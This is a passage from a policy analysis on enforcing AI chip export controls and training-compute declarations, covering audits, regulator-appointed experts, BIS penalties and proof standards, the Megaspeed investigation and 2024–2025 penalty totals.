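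Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits of AI developers from 2028. In ordinary commercial practice, the developer would choose the auditor, pay the fee and see the findings first, so the safeguards in the right-hand column matter for these audits too. For compute declarations, the audit's scope matters even more, because an auditor could thoroughly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework without reading any cloud bills. To test a compute declaration, the auditor would need the scheduler logs, token counts and payments ledger. The state would need the full findings, because a one-page opinion would not show which clusters the auditor had examined.

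A developer that wrongly places itself below a law's compute threshold won't hire an auditor, so the audits will mostly check companies that have admitted the law covers them.

California's AB 1405 proposes a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct to the state. That would help a regulator notice an auditor whose clients keep failing later inspections. But the client's contract or the law that requires the audit would still determine who pays the auditor and what the auditor may see.

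### Experts who work for the regulator

Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model, and they must be independent of AI providers. The Commission chooses the experts and receives their findings, which avoids the auditor's main conflict of interest, but it also has to pay them.

The AI Office also buys technical help through public tenders. In 2025 it advertised about €9 million of work on AI safety in six lots, none of which was for checking training compute. Five covered risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents.

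A compute review would cost much less. If an expert charges €1,500 a day and needs 20 days to recalculate a declared figure from logs and token counts, the review costs €30,000. For the price of the 2025 tender, the AI Office could commission 300 reviews, which is about the highest forecast for the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. It would probably run out of qualified reviewers before it ran out of money. Many people who understand large training runs work for the developers, have worked for them or hope to, so the AI Office should ask about past employers, shareholdings and job applications before showing anyone a competitor's logs.

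An expert can work only with the records the regulator has obtained. If the developer leaves out invoices from a second cloud company, the expert's total will be too low even if the calculations are correct.

### Comparing the three

| | Insider | Auditor | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the regulator | 10–30% of the collected fine under the US bill, nothing in California or the EU, plus time spent on weak tips | Low if the company pays, plus the cost of repeating some audits | Daily fees from the regulator's budget |
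| Speed | A tip can arrive before the chips leave, or never | Usually once a year | Weeks, once a contract is in place |
| Access | Whatever the person saw, including private messages | Whatever the law or contract allows | Records, models or chips that the regulator has obtained |
| Independence | May contradict managers, but a reward or grudge gives a reason to exaggerate | Weak if the company chooses and pays | Strong if the expert has no ties to the industry |

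For the missing chips in Malaysia, BIS should start with the technician, since only she knows which records are false. It should then have an inspector or auditor draw a random sample from the whole site and add the servers she named. If the inspector went straight to those servers, the technician's manager could easily guess who had talked. An expert could then examine the inventory software's edit history to see who changed the entries and when. If the history matches her account, BIS can show that the inventory is false without naming her, and the defence can't dismiss the evidence as the word of someone hoping for a reward.

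## From a false record to a penalty

The inventory software's edit history may show that a manager at the Malaysian data centre changed the entries for 100 missing chips to "away for repair". The inventory is then false, but it isn't yet clear that anyone broke the law. BIS has to identify which rule was broken and which person or company is responsible. For some charges, it also has to prove what they knew.

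Whether the data centre broke the law depends largely on where the chips went. If it sold them to another Malaysian company in October 2026, the sale may have been legal, because transfers within Malaysia did not generally need a licence until November. If it sent them to Shenzhen, it needed a licence that BIS would almost certainly have refused. An inspection shows only that the chips are gone, so BIS needs a shipping manifest, a buyer's records or a signal from the chips to show where they went.

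The data centre may also be the wrong defendant, because a tenant may have owned the chips or a reseller may have arranged the sale. The American exporter is responsible if it shipped without a required licence, or if it knew the buyer planned to divert the chips.

### Three kinds of violation

BIS can bring a civil case, which may end in a fine or a ban on exporting. The Justice Department can bring a criminal case.

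| Violation | Example | Proof for a civil penalty | Extra proof for a conviction | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing record | An exporter can't produce the purchase order for a shipment | The EAR required the record, and the company didn't keep or produce it | The person broke the rule wilfully | 20 years |
| False statement | A manager tells a BIS officer that missing chips are away for repair | The statement was false or misleading | The person knew it was false, and it mattered to the officer's work | 5 years under the general law on false statements, 20 under export-control law |
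| Unlicensed export | A reseller sends H100s to Shenzhen | The shipment needed a licence and had none | The person broke the rule wilfully | 20 years |

The maximum civil fine per violation is about $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher. Criminal fines under export-control law can reach $1 million per violation, and courts can also confiscate the proceeds.

A wrong record is often not a violation. If the data centre miscounts its chips in a spreadsheet for its own use, it has probably broken no US rule, but an exporter that loses a purchase order has broken a US rule even if the shipment was legal.

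The false statement may be the easiest of the three to prove, because BIS doesn't have to find the chips. It can show that no repair shop received them and that the manager had changed the inventory himself. The rule also covers false statements that reach BIS through someone else, such as when an exporter copies a buyer's false end-user statement into a licence application.

Sentences can be far below the maximum. In October 2024, a man who had filed false export documents for a stolen-vehicle smuggling operation received six months of home confinement, two years of probation and a $4,000 fine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

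### Knowledge and the burden of proof

In a civil case over an unlicensed export to China, BIS generally doesn't have to prove that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. But some rules, including the November 2026 rule on remote access, apply only if the exporter knows certain facts. BIS can presume that knowledge if the exporter ignored a red flag.

Wilfulness is harder to prove than knowledge. Prosecutors usually have to show that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, though not which regulation it broke. A shipping clerk who knew that servers were going to Shenzhen did not necessarily know that the shipment was illegal. A jury could infer that she did if she also removed the serial-number labels and told a colleague not to mention the shipment in his emails.

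The standard of proof is also higher in criminal cases. Prosecutors have to prove a violation beyond reasonable doubt, while BIS can impose a civil penalty by showing that a violation is more likely than not. Courts don't work with percentages, but evidence that made it 70% likely that the chips went to China would be enough for a civil penalty and well short of what a conviction requires.

BIS makes little use of this lower standard because it is reportedly reluctant to fine companies without evidence that they acted knowingly. Grunewald sees this as part of a wider problem in which neither BIS nor the exporters can fully see where chips end up or who owns them. If BIS penalised more exporters for mere carelessness, exporters would have a stronger reason to find out.

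The European Commission has an easier task because it can fine a model provider for a false answer that was only negligent. If a developer left out the compute for its synthetic data because nobody checked, the Commission could fine it without proving that the developer lied.

### Steps that need less proof

BIS can do a good deal before it has enough evidence for a penalty.

| Step | What BIS needs | Effect |
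|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | An authorised inquiry to which the records are relevant | The company must produce records or testify |
| Warning letter | Its own view that a violation probably happened | No fine, but a record that counts against the company next time |
| Licence denial | Doubt about the user or the use | Stops a proposed shipment |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts | The company's suppliers need a licence for future sales |
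| Civil penalty | Proof that a violation is more likely than not | Fine or export ban |
| Prosecution (by the Justice Department) | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, fines and confiscation |

BIS can issue a subpoena without showing that anyone broke a rule, and a US court can enforce it. A company with no presence in the United States can usually ignore a subpoena, so BIS is more likely to send one to the company's American supplier.

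Companies make voluntary self-disclosures, which are reports of their own violations, mainly because BIS's penalty guidelines then roughly halve the starting figure for the fine. In a serious case over the 100 missing chips, the fine would start at about $3 million if the company reported the violation first, instead of the maximum of $6 million. Companies have less reason to report a violation they think nobody will find, so disclosures come mostly from firms that have something to lose and whose compliance departments have already recorded the problem.

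BIS needs the least evidence to deny a licence, because the applicant has to persuade it that the sale is safe, but denial only affects companies that apply.

The Entity List reaches further. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, rather than BIS alone, decides which companies are on it. The committee adds a company by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously, according to a notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). Three votes are therefore enough to list a company, and one can keep it listed. Listing is a severe consequence for a company that has never had a trial, but it is meant to prevent future diversion and doesn't establish guilt.

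### The Megaspeed case

US officials have used most of these steps against Megaspeed, the Singapore-based importer, but no prosecution had followed by early December 2026. C4ADS says Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), dated 17 November, gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for possible chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

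Asking Nvidia first was sensible because its records gave the agents figures to compare with what they saw and heard at Megaspeed. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises companies that buy chips through distributors to expect the government to read about their purchases in a supplier's files before contacting them. It also notes that the joint statement doesn't identify any charges, the regulations at issue or the goods involved.

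Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). The ministry says that the American check took place on 24 June 2025 and was voluntary, and that Singapore learned only then of US interest in Megaspeed.

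The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia. Police couldn't tell from the companies' declarations in Singapore whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, so they needed records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up. Singapore says it asked US authorities in July 2025 to help it get information from Super Micro, repeated the request several times from September, and received little. When The Straits Times asked about this complaint for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI didn't reply, and the Justice Department referred the newspaper to its earlier charges in the Super Micro case.

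In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. But it found that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information about her role, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. The false statement was easier to establish than an offence over the declarations because police already had the evidence for it. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

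Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected or reviewed it over six months and confirmed that there was "no evidence of any violations". Nvidia also says investigators debunked the diversion claims in 2025. But the Malaysian ministry says it never cleared Megaspeed or its subsidiary Speedmatrix, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. BIS doesn't appear to have published the result of its check. Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to review its chip inventory, which could produce useful records, although Megaspeed chose the firm.

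Nvidia's part in the investigation is also disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to Stanciuc (2026). The joint statement mentions no halt and presents the Justice Department's role as the next stage. Both accounts could be true, since Commerce may have stopped its own work before prosecutors took over. Congressional Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the case, according to Outlook India (2026).

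The New York Times also reported that Speedmatrix received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia's no-sell decision. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Permission to ship that many chips should be recorded in a letter or at least an email, so Nvidia's claim should be easy to check.

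Another allegation is that Alibaba used Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre through Megaspeed and Speedmatrix. The data centre's owner, YTL, denies it. The proof would be in customer records, since the chips could all be in their racks even if the allegation is true. It is also less clear that such an arrangement was illegal before November 2026, because BIS's position on remote access was contestable until then.

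For most of this time, Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Senator Cantwell complained on 15 November 2026 that Commerce had delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings. The Treasury sometimes has a vote on the committee, and its Secretary, Scott Bessent, had also publicly criticised the omission, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

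Commerce listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November, 17 months after the end-use check. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that the stated ground was a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. The notice names no diverted products or recipients.

Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, argues that Commerce's listing of Megaspeed will do almost nothing to stop the company from getting Nvidia's AI processors. Commerce left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and most of Nvidia's processors come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the listing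 makes Commerce likely to refuse licences that were already required. The reply seems right for the H100 and faster chips, but McGuire's objection still applies to slower chips that the separate rule doesn't cover.

Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, is one of the seven. Alibaba says the listing is a mistake and that Apex never diverted controlled chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Even if Alibaba is right, Apex can come off the list only if all the agencies on the committee agree.

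### What the penalty totals show

US penalties in export cases rose from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to about $324 million in 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, confiscations and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million |

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this an 18-fold increase, but its own figures give a factor of about 20. The joint statement on Megaspeed says the 18-fold increase is relative to "the Biden administration", but the baseline is only one year of low penalties. In 2023, under President Biden, the bureau fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei.

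Cadence Design Systems accounts for most of the rise in civil penalties. It agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million, 88% of the civil total for fiscal 2025. BIS completed 53 civil cases that fiscal year, and penalties in the other 52 averaged about $250,000.

Cadence exported chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organisations on the Entity List, and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. One customer, a military university, bought under another name, but employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew its real identity. The law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, so Cadence couldn't rely on the name in its sales records.

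In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for exporting chip-making machines to a company on the Entity List. BIS says the penalty was the maximum the law allowed. If BIS calculated it by doubling the value of the sales, the machines were worth about $126 million.

Both cases involved large American sellers that had recorded their sales, had assets in the United States and wanted to keep exporting, and the customers were already on a public list. None of this applies to a smuggler in Penang who resells 100 chips for cash, and neither case was about diverted AI chips.

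The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much diversion goes undetected. They depend on which cases BIS finds, how valuable the sales were and when the companies settle. They also cover every kind of controlled export, and convictions in fiscal 2025 included cases involving guns sent to Mexico and aircraft parts sent to Venezuela. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, which would be worth about $20 billion at $30,000 each. Even if the whole $324 million had been for chips, it would be less than 2% of that.

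The number of defendants has the same weakness. According to the joint statement, 17 people or companies have been charged with semiconductor smuggling in six investigations under the current administration. Six investigations could mean that there are few smugglers or that BIS finds few of them.

BIS also issued 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, detained 705 shipments and seized 232. The detentions and seizures may be more useful against diversion than the fines, because they can stop goods before they leave.

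### The limits of enforcement through records

Much of the evidence is abroad. Singapore needed American records, while US investigators need records from Singapore and Malaysia, and each government enforces its own law. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that Singapore does not enforce US export controls and that Washington had not provided all the information Singapore had requested. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that the two countries are working out a way for the US to enforce its controls itself.

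Lying on a declaration is usually illegal under local law, even where the export itself is not. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud by false representation in server purchases. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as under US export-control law. A foreign government may be more willing to prosecute a lie told to its own companies than a breach of American rules. But it still needs the American supplier's records to prove the lie, so the US should send them promptly.

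Shell companies can dissolve before anyone fines them, but BIS can still act against the people and addresses behind them. Prosecutors can charge individuals, and in fiscal 2025 BIS banned 29 convicted people and companies from exporting. In 2024 it also added several Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List, so a new company that registers at one of them faces the same licence requirements as the last. Both measures make smuggling harder, but a smuggler who finds a new director and a new address will get around them for a while.

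BIS also depends on suppliers whose conduct may be in question. Nvidia held the sales records Commerce wanted, earned money from the sales and, according to the New York Times, had its lawyer intervene. A supplier could delay, interpret the request narrowly or warn the customer. But its records must match those of the server makers, the freight companies and its own financial auditors, and destroying records that BIS has requested is itself a violation. BIS should therefore ask several companies at once. If it had requested Super Micro's records of sales to Megaspeed in the same week as Nvidia's, gaps would have been much harder to hide.

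Political pressure is harder to answer. Before 23 November 2026, Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June that the US had held off adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had tried to weaken limits on AI chip sales. The same report said that a client of the financial firm he used to run, which his sons now lead, owns a planned Malaysian data centre expected to serve a Chinese technology company. This doesn't show that he interfered in the Megaspeed case, but it gives outsiders reason to ask who makes these decisions. Even the joint statement, which is meant to correct the public record, credits the investigation to Lutnick's leadership.

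BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which is led by a political appointee, so it has never been independent in the way a court is. The best protection is that others can act when Commerce doesn't. Three other departments can outvote it on the Entity List. MeriTalk reports BIS as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule on remote access. Congress can demand documents, and a judge has to approve a guilty plea. But all the departments answer to the same president, who can also overrule them. Publishing the date and result of each end-use check after a year or two would help, because outsiders could then see how long BIS had waited to act on what it knew.

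Penalties also tend to come after the chips have already been used. In the 17 months between the check on Megaspeed and its listing, 1,000 diverted H100s at 40% utilisation could have performed about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model above the EU threshold. Cadence's settlement covered sales going back to 2015.

A late penalty can still deter future diversion. Suppose a reseller would make $1.5 million by diverting the 100 chips. If the maximum fine is $6 million, diversion is unprofitable when the chance of paying it is above 25%. Few resellers abroad can expect a chance that high. An American server maker might, and its executives would also have to consider prison. For everyone else, BIS achieves more by acting early than by seeking penalties, because it can refuse licences and stop shipments on evidence that wouldn't win a trial.

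### False compute declarations

No authority appears to have penalised a developer for a false training-compute declaration. Authorities have had little opportunity to do so, because the European Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026 and no US law appears to require developers to report training compute.

The developer that declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be one of the first. The Commission would have to show that the 3 × 10²⁴ spent on synthetic text counted towards the threshold, and the developer could argue that the guidelines saying so aren't binding. A case over an incomplete answer would avoid much of that argument. If the Commission had asked for every run connected with the model, leaving out the run on the rented cluster would make the answer incomplete whether or not its compute counted. The Commission would then have to prove only that the run existed, that it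 was connected with the model, and that leaving it out was at least negligent.
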